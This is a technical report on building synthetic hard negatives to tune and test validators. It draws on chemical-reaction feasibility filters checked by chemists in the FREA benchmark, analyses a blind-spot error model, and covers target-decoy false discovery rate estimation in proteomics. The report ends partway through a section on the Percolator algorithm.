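# Synthetic hard negatives for tuning validators when expert-confirmed negatives are scarce

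## Why validators are tuned on made-up errors

A validator is a classifier, scoring model or language-model judge that accepts or rejects proposed items. Chemists use validators to discard machine-proposed reactions that would not work, and mathematicians use them to look for broken steps in machine-written proofs. To tune a validator, a developer needs examples of items that are right and items that look right but are wrong. Experts have usually confirmed very few of the second kind, so developers create their own to train and test on.

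Airport baggage screening works in much the same way, with a person in the validator's place. A screener looks at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never sees a bomb. Many airports therefore use a system that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* A screener who catches one learns immediately that the threat was fictitious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that an operator whose monthly score drops below a set standard has to attend remedial training. The fake weapons are used both to train screeners and to measure their performance, and they do either job well only if they resemble real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues point to artifacts and unrealistic scenes in some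 of the projected images, and a screener could learn to spot the artifacts without getting better at spotting weapons.

### The terms

A *candidate* is anything a validator judges, such as a bag, a reaction, a proof or a piece of code. A *positive* is a candidate that is actually valid, and a *negative* is one that is actually invalid, regardless of the validator's verdict. In this report, a harmless bag is therefore a positive and a bag with a gun in it is a negative, whereas medicine and security often use "positive" for the thing they are searching for, such as a tumour or a weapon.

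A *hard negative* is an invalid candidate that could be mistaken for a valid one. Tuning a validator on easy negatives improves it little, since it would have rejected them anyway. In computer vision, for instance, *Same or Not?* (2025) builds hard negatives from pairs of distinct objects that look alike. Software shortlists similar images, and human annotators drop the pairs they find too easy.

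A negative's origin matters as much as its difficulty. A *synthetic negative* is a candidate that a rule, a person or a model made invalid on purpose. A *natural negative* is a mistake made in ordinary use by a person or system trying to be right. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors of language models' false statements, adds a middle category, the semi-natural error, which is a genuine mistake that a model makes under conditions the developer arranged to make mistakes likely. The reason for making synthetic negatives is *transfer*, the improvement on natural negatives that results from tuning on synthetic ones.

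An *expert label* is a qualified person's verdict on a candidate, ideally made without knowing where the candidate came from. *Purity* is the share of intended negatives that experts agree are invalid. It is often below 100%, because an attempt to make an invalid candidate can produce a valid one. For *FREA*, a benchmark of chemical reactions, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two chemists judge 289 reactions that five automatic methods had generated as negatives. The chemists, who could not see the source of any reaction, found 33 feasible, so purity was 256 out of 289, or about 89%.

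A validator's true negative rate (*TNR*) is the share of invalid candidates (negatives) that it rejects, and its false negative rate (*FNR*) is the share of valid candidates (positives) that it rejects. Many validators score each candidate and reject those that fall below a threshold the developer picks. A stricter threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the validator scores a random positive above a random negative, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking.

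### Why experts have confirmed so few negatives

Wrong candidates are common, but convincing ones that an expert has examined and found wrong are scarce. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They classed 13 as addressed, and eight of those already had a solution in the literature. When success is that uncommon, failed attempts accumulate quickly.

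Part of the reason is that many failures go unpublished. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* reports on a Springer Nature survey of more than 11,000 researchers, conducted at the end of 2024. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Chemistry has the same problem, and Yu and colleagues add that a reaction recorded as yielding nothing might still work under other conditions, so even a documented failure need not be a confirmed negative.

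Expert review is also slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems on mathematics, calls checking proofs written in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive". The supply of candidates has also grown enormously. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, so all three negative labels come from the same mistake.

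Errors that nobody has noticed carry no label or, worse, the label "valid". In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a search for such errors. He and his colleagues had a language model look for explicit counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 mathematical preprints, and the model reported major errors in about 6% of the papers. A developer who used published theorems as positives would include some negatives among them.

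Unnoticed errors also make it hard to measure how good a validator is. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a language-model checker over published AI papers and had people review 316 of the mistakes it flagged. The reviewers confirmed 263. This shows how often the checker's flags are right, but not how many mistakes it missed, since nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a published paper. To estimate that, Bianchi and colleagues created synthetic negatives by planting a known number of mistakes, 90, in copies of five papers. The checker found 60% of them. That rate applies to natural errors only if the checker finds both kinds about equally often.

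### What an accepted negative costs

Each negative that a validator accepts goes on to a human reviewer, or into use. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a paper mainly about checking mathematical proofs, turn this into a formula. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid. The validator passes a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of all candidates as valid ones correctly kept, and a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) as invalid ones wrongly kept. An expert has to review both groups. Dividing the total by the valid part gives the number of reviews for each valid candidate kept:

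reviews per valid candidate kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid candidate itself, and the fraction counts the invalid candidates that the expert reads along with it.

If 5% of 2,000 candidates are valid, there are 100 valid candidates and 1,900 invalid ones. With an FNR of 5%, the validator keeps 95 of the valid ones. If its TNR is 80%, it also lets through 380 invalid ones, so the expert reads 475 candidates to find 95, or 5 reviews per valid candidate. If its TNR is 95%, only 95 invalid candidates get through, and the expert needs 2 reviews per valid candidate. Without a validator, the expert would need 20. TNR matters more when valid candidates are rarer. If only 13 in 700 were valid, the same two validators would require about 12 and 4 reviews per valid candidate. That ratio comes from the Erdős screening and is used here only for scale, since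 it counts problems and not candidate solutions.

FNR barely affects this number. In the first case, doubling FNR from 5% to 10% raises it from 5 reviews to about 5.2. But a false rejection discards a valid candidate that nobody will ever read, and the formula does not count that loss. A validator that rejected half of all valid candidates could still get a very low number. Nie and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on FNR first, then look for the highest TNR within it.

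This is also why they are wary of the more familiar measures. If 5% of candidates are valid, a validator that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. AUROC can also mislead, though less obviously. One validator might rank 90% of the positives above every negative and the other 10% below every negative. Another might rank every positive above 90% of the negatives and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 90%. But if the developer requires an FNR of at most 5%, the first validator must accept some of its lowest-ranked positives, and therefore every negative, so its TNR is zero. The second can reject 90% of negatives without rejecting any positives.

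A developer can estimate FNR from valid examples alone, and most fields have plenty of those, but estimating TNR requires negatives. With 20 confirmed negatives and a true TNR of 90%, the standard error of the estimate is nearly 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a validator that requires 5 reviews from one that requires 2. With 1,000 negatives, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Synthetic negatives are appealing because developers can make thousands of them.

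### How developers make and label them

There are five common ways to make a negative:

- Edit a valid item. Yu and colleagues had two language models alter recorded reactions so that they would no longer work but would still look coherent.
- Recombine parts of valid items, for example by giving a reaction's product the starting materials of a similar reaction.
- Sample a weaker model and keep its wrong answers. These are semi-natural: the model was trying to be right, and the developer chose it because it often fails.
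- Withhold information. Belikova and Rykov cite PsiloQA, a test set whose makers took away the text that a model needed to answer a question, so that it had to answer without support.
- Have a person plant an error, as Bianchi and colleagues did in their own papers.

For document search, *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) describes a language model that receives a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one, and writes a new passage that is close to the query in wording but irrelevant or contradictory. The paper's reason for generating negatives is that those collected from existing documents tend to be either trivial or, on inspection, relevant.

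Making a candidate does not settle its label. That is a separate decision, and developers have four usual ways of taking it:

- By construction: the candidate counts as invalid because the procedure was supposed to make it so.
- By a model's vote: Nie and colleagues, labelling proposed errors in proofs, count an error as serious if at least three of five runs of a model with the reference answer in view judge it so.
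- By a formal check: a program such as Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs, tests the candidate against exact rules.
- By an expert, as with the two chemists.

A label by construction takes no extra work, but its reliability depends on the procedure's purity, which a developer cannot know without asking an expert about at least some of the candidates. The developer can then use that sample to correct the measured rates for impure labels. A model's vote is easy to collect, but five runs of one model are likely to share that model's misconceptions. Where formal checks exist, they are the most trustworthy automatic method. Epoch AI notes, however, that confidence in a proof that passes depends on someone having translated the problem into Lean correctly. A proof may also fail to compile because of a typing mistake rather than a mathematical one, so a failed check is weaker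 evidence than a successful one.

### The blind-spot error

Even if every label is right and the supply of synthetic negatives is unlimited, the measured TNR can still be badly wrong, because the method that generates the errors also determines which errors appear. Belikova and Rykov note that, in tests for false statements, natural data contain the failures that the task produces, while synthetic data contain those that the construction procedure produces.

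The size of the problem is easy to derive. Sort errors into types. Let *w* be the share of each type among natural negatives, *g* its share among the generator's negatives, and *d* the rate at which the validator rejects errors of that type. The chance that a random natural negative belongs to a given type and that the validator rejects it is *w* times *d*. Adding over all types gives the true TNR, and the same reasoning with *g* in place of *w* gives the TNR that the developer measures:

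true TNR = Σ*wd*

measured TNR = Σ*gd*

For example, a validator for proofs might encounter calculation mistakes, missing cases, and theorems applied where their conditions do not hold.

| Type of error | Natural share *w* | Generated share *g* | Rejection rate *d* | *g* × *d* | *w* × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of calculation | 50% | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Missing case | 30% | 30% | 80% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
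| Misapplied theorem | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Total (TNR) | | | | 90.5% | 73.5% |

The developer measures a 90.5% rejection rate for invalid candidates, but the true rate is 73.5%. If 5% of candidates are valid and the FNR is 5%, the developer expects 2.9 reviews per valid candidate but actually needs 6.3. Misapplied theorems make up a fifth of natural errors but about two thirds of those the validator accepts.

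The gap between the two figures is Σ(*g* − *w*)*d*. A generator with the wrong mix of errors does no harm if the validator rejects every type equally often, because the differences in share cancel. It also does little harm if it leaves out a type that the validator handles well. If the validator rejected 85% of misapplied theorems, for example, the true TNR would be 88.5%, only two points below the measured one. The harm is greater when the generator leaves out the errors that the validator misses. This *shared blind spot* is a reasonable concern when both are language models with similar training. Conversely, a generator that specialises in errors the validator misses will make the validator look worse than it is.

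Making more negatives with the same generator does not help. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of 90.5%. Tuning on a larger training set may raise the rejection rate for the first two types, and therefore the measured TNR, to 100%. If the validator still learns nothing about misapplied theorems, the true TNR will not rise above 82%.

The labeller can produce the same gap even when the generator makes all three types of error in their natural shares. Suppose the generated errors are 50% slips, 30% missing cases and 20% misapplied theorems, and a model labels them. If that model never labels a misapplied theorem as an error, and the developer discards whatever it does not confirm, the remaining negatives are 62.5% slips and 37.5% missing cases. The measured TNR is then 89.4%, nearly as inflated as before. Discarding unconfirmed errors is a sensible way to raise purity, and Nie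 and colleagues do it when they train their own validator, but it removes the errors that the labeller is worst at detecting.

All of this assumes that the validator rejects a given type of error equally often whether it is synthetic or natural, which may not be true. An edited proof may change notation at the point of the edit, just as a projected gun may have an odd outline, and a validator can learn to reject on that cue, called a *source shortcut*, without finding the error. The shortcut inflates *d* only for synthetic errors, so a developer could match the natural mix of errors perfectly and still overestimate the TNR.

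Even careful inspection of the synthetic data won't reveal either fault, but a few natural negatives can reveal a good deal. If misapplied theorems, which the generator left out, make up 20% of natural errors, a random sample of 30 natural negatives has only about a 1 in 800 chance of containing none. An expert who reads the sample can expect to find about six, which is far too few to estimate the validator's rejection rate on that type precisely, but enough to cast serious doubt on the 90.5%.

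## Chemical reactions: generated negatives checked by chemists

Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a process called retrosynthesis. They look for simpler molecules that would react to form it, then for ways to make those, and stop when they can buy all the starting molecules. Retrosynthesis software proposes more reaction steps than anyone could check by hand. Many of them would not work, so developers add a validator, usually called a filter, to discard those.

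Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, trained such a filter drawing on 12.4 million reactions. Their database contained only successful reactions, so they generated 100 million negatives. They made about 30 million by pairing a recorded reaction's starting materials (the reactants) with another product that the same reaction rule allows, and the other 70 million by applying a random rule to random reactants. The filter had an AUROC of 99% on 10 million further negatives made the same way. Yu and colleagues, whose benchmark FREA is the main subject here, cite a later reimplementation for this method of generating negatives.

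So the filter could tell published reactions from generated ones. That is the same as telling good reactions from bad ones only if the generated reactions are in fact bad, and in the same ways as the software's own bad proposals.

Later developers kept the approach. *A Quick Policy to Filter Reactions Based on Feasibility* (2020) compares three ways of generating negatives for AiZynthFinder, an open-source planning program, and recommends combining them. Gaiński, Koziarski and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Feasible Retrosynthesis using GFlowNets*, used a filter of this kind while training the model that proposes reactions, so a mistake in the filter's labels could also affect which reactions the model proposes. *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024) describes a filter with about ten generated negatives for each recorded reaction, and states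 the assumption that if a database shows certain reactants giving one product, they do not give any other. According to Yu and colleagues, developers had judged filters of this type on constructed test reactions and by their effect on the planning software. FREA, released in October 2026, compares the filters with chemists' verdicts on individual reactions.

### What the chemists were asked

The benchmark has 751 reactions from four sources:

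- 282 proposals from eight retrosynthesis models. The invalid ones are natural negatives.
- 93 database records of experiments with a yield of zero.
- 87 recorded reactions that one of two language models, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, had edited with instructions to make them infeasible.
- 289 reactions from five automatic methods for generating negatives.

The two chemists, a pharmacy professor and a postdoctoral researcher, labelled all of them blind. For each reaction, they decided whether the listed reactants could give the listed product in isolable form under some reasonable conditions, either in one step or in a credible one-pot sequence.

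That definition requires a proposal to be complete, meaning that it lists every molecule that contributes a lasting part of the product. The chemists could assume an unlisted solvent, catalyst or base, but a coupling between an acid and an amine doesn't meet the definition if the amine isn't listed. The listed molecules must also react as claimed, though the listed product can be a minor one as long as a chemist could still isolate a little of it.

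Under these rules, a proposal is "infeasible" only if it has a defect that no reasonable choice of conditions would repair. In an earlier release, Yu and colleagues used a looser rule that counted a reaction as feasible if it had any valid mechanism, regardless of the reagents it needed. They labelled all 200,000 of their generated reactions as negatives.

### Five ways to spoil one reaction

One example in that earlier release starts from a simple reaction between phenol and epichlorohydrin. Phenol is a benzene ring with an oxygen-hydrogen group attached. Epichlorohydrin is a chain of three carbons with a chlorine at one end. The two carbons at the other end form an epoxide, a strained ring, with an oxygen. Phenol's oxygen attacks the epoxide and opens it, giving 1-chloro-3-phenoxypropan-2-ol.

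The example shows what random addition did to this reaction. The other rows of the table illustrate what each method could do to it and list the chemists' verdicts on that method's actual output.

| Method | Procedure | Effect on the example | Judged infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random addition | Attach random atoms to the reactants where they react | Phenol's oxygen gains a nitrogen, and the epoxide gains a branch of five atoms | 50 of 58 (86.2%) |
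| Random replacement | Swap the reactants for similar ones from other reactions | 4-methylphenol replaces phenol, though the product has no methyl group | 53 of 57 (93.0%) |
| New center | Cut the product at a different bond and complete the pieces into reactants | The cut falls between the benzene ring and the oxygen, giving chlorobenzene and a chlorinated diol | 54 of 58 (93.1%) |
| Forward template | Apply a known reaction rule to the same reactants | Phenol displaces the chlorine and leaves the epoxide intact, giving phenyl glycidyl ether | 44 of 57 (77.2%) |
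| Elementary template | Chain two to four small mechanistic steps from the same reactants | A carbon of phenol's ring, instead of its oxygen, bonds to the epoxide | 55 of 59 (93.2%) |

The first three methods keep the product and change the reactants, while the two template methods keep the reactants and change the product. None of them checks that the resulting reaction fails. New center comes closest, because it uses one model to suggest where to cut the product and another to complete the pieces, then picks suggestions that the models ranked low. But a low rank only means that a model rated the reactants as unlikely.

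The forward-template row shows how a sensible procedure can produce a wrong label. Manufacturers make phenyl glycidyl ether from phenol and epichlorohydrin, with sodium hydroxide as the base, and FREA's rules let a chemist assume the base. If the database listed only the chlorinated product for these reactants, the method would output this valid reaction as a negative. Yu and colleagues remove any candidate whose product the database records for the same reactants, but this filter can't catch valid reactions missing from the database.

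### Where the labels were wrong

The forward-template method produced 13 of the 33 feasible reactions that bring overall purity down to 89%. Its own purity of 77.2% is a direct test of the assumption that unrecorded products do not form. Part of the shortfall arises because a product that does not form under the recorded conditions may form under others, and FREA then counts the reaction as feasible. This standard is appropriate for a planning program, because a proposed step usually comes without conditions and the chemist can choose them.

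The same rule explains why the chemists judged 79 of the 93 zero-yield records feasible. Used as negatives, these failed experiments would have had a purity of 15%, far below that of any of the synthetic methods. But the chemists ran no experiments, so in some cases the failed attempt may be better evidence than their judgment.

The chemists found 32 of the 87 reactions edited by language models to be feasible (15 of GPT-5.4's 45 and 17 of Claude's 42). Yu and colleagues do not report how many edits the models made or how they chose these 87, so this proportion shouldn't be read as the models' general failure rate. It does show that a reaction can't be labeled infeasible just because a model was told to make it so.

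The chemists labelled 759 reactions independently and agreed on 77.9% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling with the same overall share of each label, which here is about half the reactions. The chemists later settled 119 of their 168 disagreements together, and the benchmark excludes the other 49.

Those missing cases affect purity only slightly. The counts are consistent with an original pool of 300 candidates, 60 from each generation method, in which case 11 of the 49 unresolved reactions were generated. Depending on how the chemists label those 11, purity would be between 85% and 89%. The disagreement matters more for judging validators, because when two qualified people differ on more than a fifth of the reactions, a validator's output can sometimes be defensible even if it differs from their final verdict.

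### How a forward model ranks reactions backwards

Chemists often use a forward model as a validator. Such a model takes reactants and predicts the product, and developers train it on recorded reactions, with no negatives at all. To validate a proposal, they check how probable the model considers the proposed product. Software writes molecules as strings of text, so the score is an average over the pieces of text *t*₁ to *t*ₙ that spell out the product *P*, given the reactants *R*:

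score(*R*, *P*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *R*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Yu and colleagues tested two forward models, Chemformer and BARTSmiles. On the retrosynthesis proposals, BARTSmiles had an AUROC of 78.9%, the highest of any scoring system they evaluated. But when the task was to separate new-center negatives from the 33 feasible generated reactions, the AUROC was 26.2% for Chemformer and 32.5% for BARTSmiles. Both are well below chance, and reversing either model's ranking would have placed the feasible reaction above the negative in about 70% of pairs.

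A likely reason is that the score compares possible products for given reactants, and gives little indication of whether those reactants would react at all. The model was trained only on reactions that worked, so it learned to predict a product every time. In a new-center negative, the reactants are pieces of a real product with something attached where the cut was. Joining them up again is the obvious prediction, even if no chemist could make the pieces join. The feasible reactions it is compared with are at a disadvantage, because in 17 of the 33 a template method had replaced the recorded product with another one that also forms. A model that has learned to predict the chlorinated product from phenol and epichlorohydrin will give phenyl glycidyl ether a low score, although both are obtainable. Yu and colleagues also suggest that this preference for the recorded product is why forward models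 reject feasible edits in general.

The low AUROC could partly reflect differences between methods, because the 33 feasible reactions come from all five. Those differences do not seem to explain it fully. When Yu and colleagues compared new-center negatives only with feasible new-center reactions, a version of BARTSmiles with some extra training on recorded reactions scored 25.5%. However, that comparison included only four feasible reactions.

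This has a large effect on the measured rejection rate. At Yu and colleagues' chosen threshold, BARTSmiles rejected all 152 negatives made by random replacement and the two template methods. It rejected only 33 of the 54 new-center negatives, accepting 39% of these infeasible reactions but just 18% of the feasible generated ones. A developer who tested only on template negatives would report a TNR of 100%, although the TNR on infeasible proposals from real retrosynthesis models was 80%.

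Language models had different weaknesses. Given only the written criterion, Claude Opus 5 rejected at least 83% of the negatives from every generation method, including new center, but it also rejected two thirds of the feasible generated reactions. On real proposals, it accepted 82% of the feasible reactions and rejected 58% of the infeasible ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were each somewhat less accurate on reactions edited by an older model from their own company than on those edited by the other company's model, but each group had only about 45 reactions, so this is not clear evidence that a language model shares the blind spots of its own family.

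### Training with generated negatives

If forward models go wrong on new-center reactions, training on such reactions should help, and Yu and colleagues had more than 12 million generated negatives in their training set. They started two runs from the same BARTSmiles forward model and gave both one more pass through the same 800,000 recorded reactions. The control only practised predicting products. The other run also saw a generated negative for each recorded reaction and had an additional penalty:

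penalty = −log σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the score of the recorded reaction, *s*⁻ is the score of its negative, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as *s*⁺ increases relative to *s*⁻.

Averaged over the four sources, AUROC was 71.4% for the control and 75.2% with negatives. The gain was 9.0 points on generated reactions, 4.3 on zero-yield records and 2.6 on the language models' edits. AUROC fell by 0.7 points on retrosynthesis proposals, the source that matters most for a working filter. With three times as much training, the gain on generated reactions was still 9.0 points, but the drop on proposals grew to 4.0.

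The 9.0-point difference combines gains on two types of negatives with a loss on a third. Compared with the original forward model, the one trained with negatives rose from 32.5% to 94.2% on new-center negatives and from 46.1% to 72.7% on random additions, but fell from 79.8% to 53.4% on random replacements.

These comparisons all use one training run per setting. Yu and colleagues also apply the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons because a few differences will look real by chance. None of the differences between the runs with and without negatives remains statistically significant after the correction, so neither the gains nor the losses are well established.

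One of the twelve comparisons in that analysis does survive, and it counts against the usual practice. Yu and colleagues also trained BARTSmiles directly as a classifier, on about 7 million pairs of recorded and generated reactions. On held-out generated pairs, this classifier had an AUROC of 98.8%, almost the same as Segler and colleagues reported for their filter. On retrosynthesis proposals it scored 67.8%, 11.1 points lower than the forward model trained without negatives.

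AiZynthFinder's released filter did even worse. Its developers trained it on template-generated negatives, and it scored 89.0% on FREA's forward-template pairs and 58.0% on its new-center pairs. On real proposals it scored 57.0%, with a confidence interval that includes chance. The filter's inputs omit reagents and the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, so the training negatives may not be the only cause of its poor performance.

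### One method at a time

The mixture of negatives might have hidden one useful method among four poor ones. Yu and colleagues therefore trained seven more versions from the same starting point: one without negatives, one for each generation method, and one with equal shares of all five. They fixed the design and analysis before training began. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, relative to the version without negatives.

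| Negatives used in training | Retrosynthesis proposals | Generated reactions | Mean of four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random addition | +1.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Random replacement | +1.3 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| New center | −2.8 | +12.1 | +2.2 |
| Forward template | −6.9 | −12.4 | −6.4 |
| Elementary template | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Equal mixture | −2.3 | +7.7 | +2.3 |

A developer who chose a method by its results on generated reactions would pick new center, which gained 12.1 points, but the resulting filter would rank real proposals slightly worse than before. Random replacement has an unremarkable result on generated reactions but the best result on real proposals and the best mean.

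Only the 6.4-point fall in the mean for forward templates remains significant after correction (adjusted *p* = 0.001); the 3.2-point gain for random replacement does not (adjusted *p* = 0.08). These tests account for chance in which reactions ended up in the benchmark, but not for variation between training runs. The two experiments give a rough idea of how large that variation can be, because each includes a run without negatives, trained by the same recipe on a different selection of recorded reactions. These two runs scored 76.5% and 79.0% on zero-yield records, so changes of two or three points on that source could easily be noise. On proposals they differed by only 0.2 points, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence that results there are stable.

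Yu and colleagues predicted in advance that random replacement would do at least as well as any other kind of negative, that forward templates would do worst of the five methods, and that the mixture would bring no improvement on real proposals. The results agreed with all three predictions, which makes the overall pattern more credible than the individual differences.

### Thresholds set on generated pairs

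AUROC measures ranking, but a filter also needs a threshold. Yu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize balanced accuracy on 10,000 pairs of recorded reactions and generated negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of TNR and the share of valid candidates accepted. They then applied each threshold unchanged to FREA.

Training with the mixture of negatives raised mean AUROC, which measures ranking, from the original forward model's 72.8% to 75.2%. But mean balanced accuracy, which measures actual decisions, fell from 64.4% to 62.9%. The negatives probably did not cause the fall, because balanced accuracy also dropped, to 62.4%, in the control without them. Compared with that control, the mixture improved AUROC by 3.8 points but balanced accuracy by only about half a point.

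The average also conceals changes in opposite directions:

| Candidates | Measure | Original forward model | Trained with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosynthesis proposals | TNR | 80.0% | 61.2% |
| Retrosynthesis proposals | FNR | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| Generated reactions | TNR | 88.7% | 97.7% |
| Generated reactions | FNR | 81.8% | 87.9% |

With its new threshold, the filter rejected more generated reactions than before, including nearly every generated negative, as its training encouraged. But it also accepted more real proposals, including almost twice as many infeasible ones. Of the proposals it accepted, 81.4% were feasible, compared with 87.9% for the original filter.

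The pairs used to set the threshold help explain this. Every valid example is a recorded reaction, and every generated reaction counts as invalid, including the roughly one in nine that a chemist would accept. The best threshold for these pairs therefore separates recorded reactions from generated ones. It can reject a feasible reaction that nobody has recorded, which is why the filter rejected 29 of the 33 feasible generated reactions.

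This also affects developers who set the threshold by FNR. *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* sets its filter's threshold to accept about 95% of recorded reactions, so the FNR is about 5% for reactions like those in the database. On FREA, the original BARTSmiles model accepted 94.9% of the feasible zero-yield reactions, which come from the same kind of records, but only 62.9% of the feasible proposals. In use, the filter screens proposals, and the feasible ones that nobody has tried are the most useful to a planning program.

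### Three hypotheses about better negatives

Yu and colleagues put forward three explanations for the poor transfer and propose a test for each.

One possible explanation is label noise. Forward templates had both the lowest purity and the largest loss, and each mislabelled reaction trains the validator to reject a valid alternative. The proposed test is to have experts look for recurring labelling errors, then remove or down-weight doubtful candidates while keeping the generation method the same. At present, the effects of noise and generation method can't be separated. The validator may also have had little to learn from forward templates, since the original forward model already ranked their negatives well. If the correct labels added little, the wrong ones could do proportionately more harm.

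Random replacement, new center and elementary templates all have a purity of about 93% but had different effects, so noise cannot explain all of the differences between methods. Yu and colleagues next suggest that some negatives are too easy to recognise by superficial features. They trained a simple classifier on 58 descriptors, such as molecular weight and numbers of atoms and rings. It separated new-center negatives from recorded reactions with an AUROC of 98.5%, elementary-template negatives with 91.5% and random replacements with 86.4%. A validator that relied on such features would be using a source shortcut, a problem that also arises with machine-written documents. A developer could test this explanation by matching the negatives to recorded reactions on these descriptors while holding purity constant.

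The evidence for this is suggestive at best. On retrosynthesis proposals, the three methods fall in the order the hypothesis predicts. The negatives that were hardest to recognise gave a gain of 1.3 points, the next hardest a loss of 0.3, and the easiest a loss of 2.8. But three methods would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the order doesn't hold for the mean of the four sources, where new center did better than elementary templates.

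The remaining hypothesis is that the synthetic negatives contain the wrong kinds of errors. New center and the mixture both improved results on generated reactions and worsened them on proposals, as one would expect if retrosynthesis models make other kinds of mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts review a separate set of proposals, identify recurring mistakes, and use them to decide which negatives to generate and in what proportions. A further set, held out from this process, would show whether the new negatives help. This is the most direct of the three tests, and the only one that requires experts to examine natural negatives before anyone generates synthetic ones. FREA contains only 85 infeasible proposals, and developers can't test new negatives on the proposals they used to design them.

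## Protein identification: decoy sequences as known false matches

To find out which proteins a biological sample contains, researchers use an enzyme to cut the proteins into short chains of amino acids called peptides, then run the peptides through a mass spectrometer. The instrument breaks them into fragments and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. A program called a search engine compares each spectrum with the spectra predicted for peptides in a database of the organism's proteins and reports the best match.

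In this field the candidates are matches between spectra and peptides, and the validator is a score with a threshold. The search engine nearly always finds a best match for a spectrum, even if the peptide that produced it is missing from the database. Spivak, Weston and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements to the Percolator algorithm for peptide identification from shotgun proteomics*, expect 50% to 90% of these best matches to be wrong. One of their yeast experiments produced 69,705 matches, far too many to check by hand. A person looking at a doubtful spectrum also has little evidence beyond the fragment masses that the program has already compared. An expert audit like the one the chemists did for FREA is therefore not practical. Instead, researchers add known false sequences to the database and count how often the search engine picks them.

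### Target–decoy search

The false sequences are called decoys, and the real ones targets. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Make a decoy for each target peptide by reversing or shuffling its amino acids. With a letter for each amino acid, PEPTIDE becomes DITPEPE. The last letter stays in place because the enzyme cuts only next to certain amino acids.
2. Search every spectrum against targets and decoys together, and keep only the best match. Many programs then compare each target peptide with its own decoy and keep whichever scored higher.
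3. Rank the remaining matches by score.
4. Accept the longest list from the top of the ranking whose estimated error is within a chosen limit, usually 1%, and remove the decoys from it.

The error in question is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of accepted matches that are wrong. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give the estimate as:

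estimated FDR = (decoys + 1) / targets

If 1,000 target matches and 9 decoy matches pass the threshold, the estimated FDR is (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1%. The 9 decoys indicate that about 9 of the 1,000 target matches are wrong, though not which ones. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious. By the earlier formula for expert review, an FDR of 1% means about 1.01 reviews per valid match. The developer can get this figure without knowing the share of valid candidates or the TNR, because the decoys go through the same search as the targets.

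### The equal-chance assumption

Decoys have almost perfect purity, since a shuffled peptide is very unlikely to be in the sample. But they also have to receive enough of the wrong matches. The rule provably keeps the FDR within the limit if a wrong match is at least as likely to land on a decoy as on a target, whatever its score and whatever happens to the other matches. If 60% of wrong matches landed on targets, there would be 1.5 wrong target matches for every decoy match. Nine decoy matches would then mean about 13.5 wrong target matches, and the true rate would be about 1.35% instead of 1%.

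Kong and colleagues, who developed the search engine MSFragger, tested the assumption on natural negatives. They took spectra from peptides that carried a small chemical change, such as an added oxygen atom, and ran searches that did not allow for the change. The searches could not return the right answer, so every match should have been wrong and about half should have been decoys. They reported six targets per decoy for one kind of change and nine for another, which would make decoy-based estimates of false matches far too low.

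Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control*, repeated the test on the same data and found that only 55.5% and 53.2% of the matches were targets. Some spectra came from two peptides, so a supposedly wrong match could be right. Without those spectra, the figures were 54.3% and 52.3%. Even at 54.3%, nine decoys would represent about 10.7 wrong target matches, so an estimate of 1% would barely change.

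That result applies to scores taken directly from a search engine. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues argue in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification* (2022) that even popular methods often violate the assumption. Training the validator on the decoys is one way to violate it.

### Percolator

A search engine's raw score is a crude validator. Granholm, Noble and Käll (2012) point out in *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* that one widely used engine gives lower scores to peptides with a single electric charge than to peptides with several. A single threshold therefore rejects some correct matches for singly charged peptides and accepts some wrong matches for multiply charged ones.

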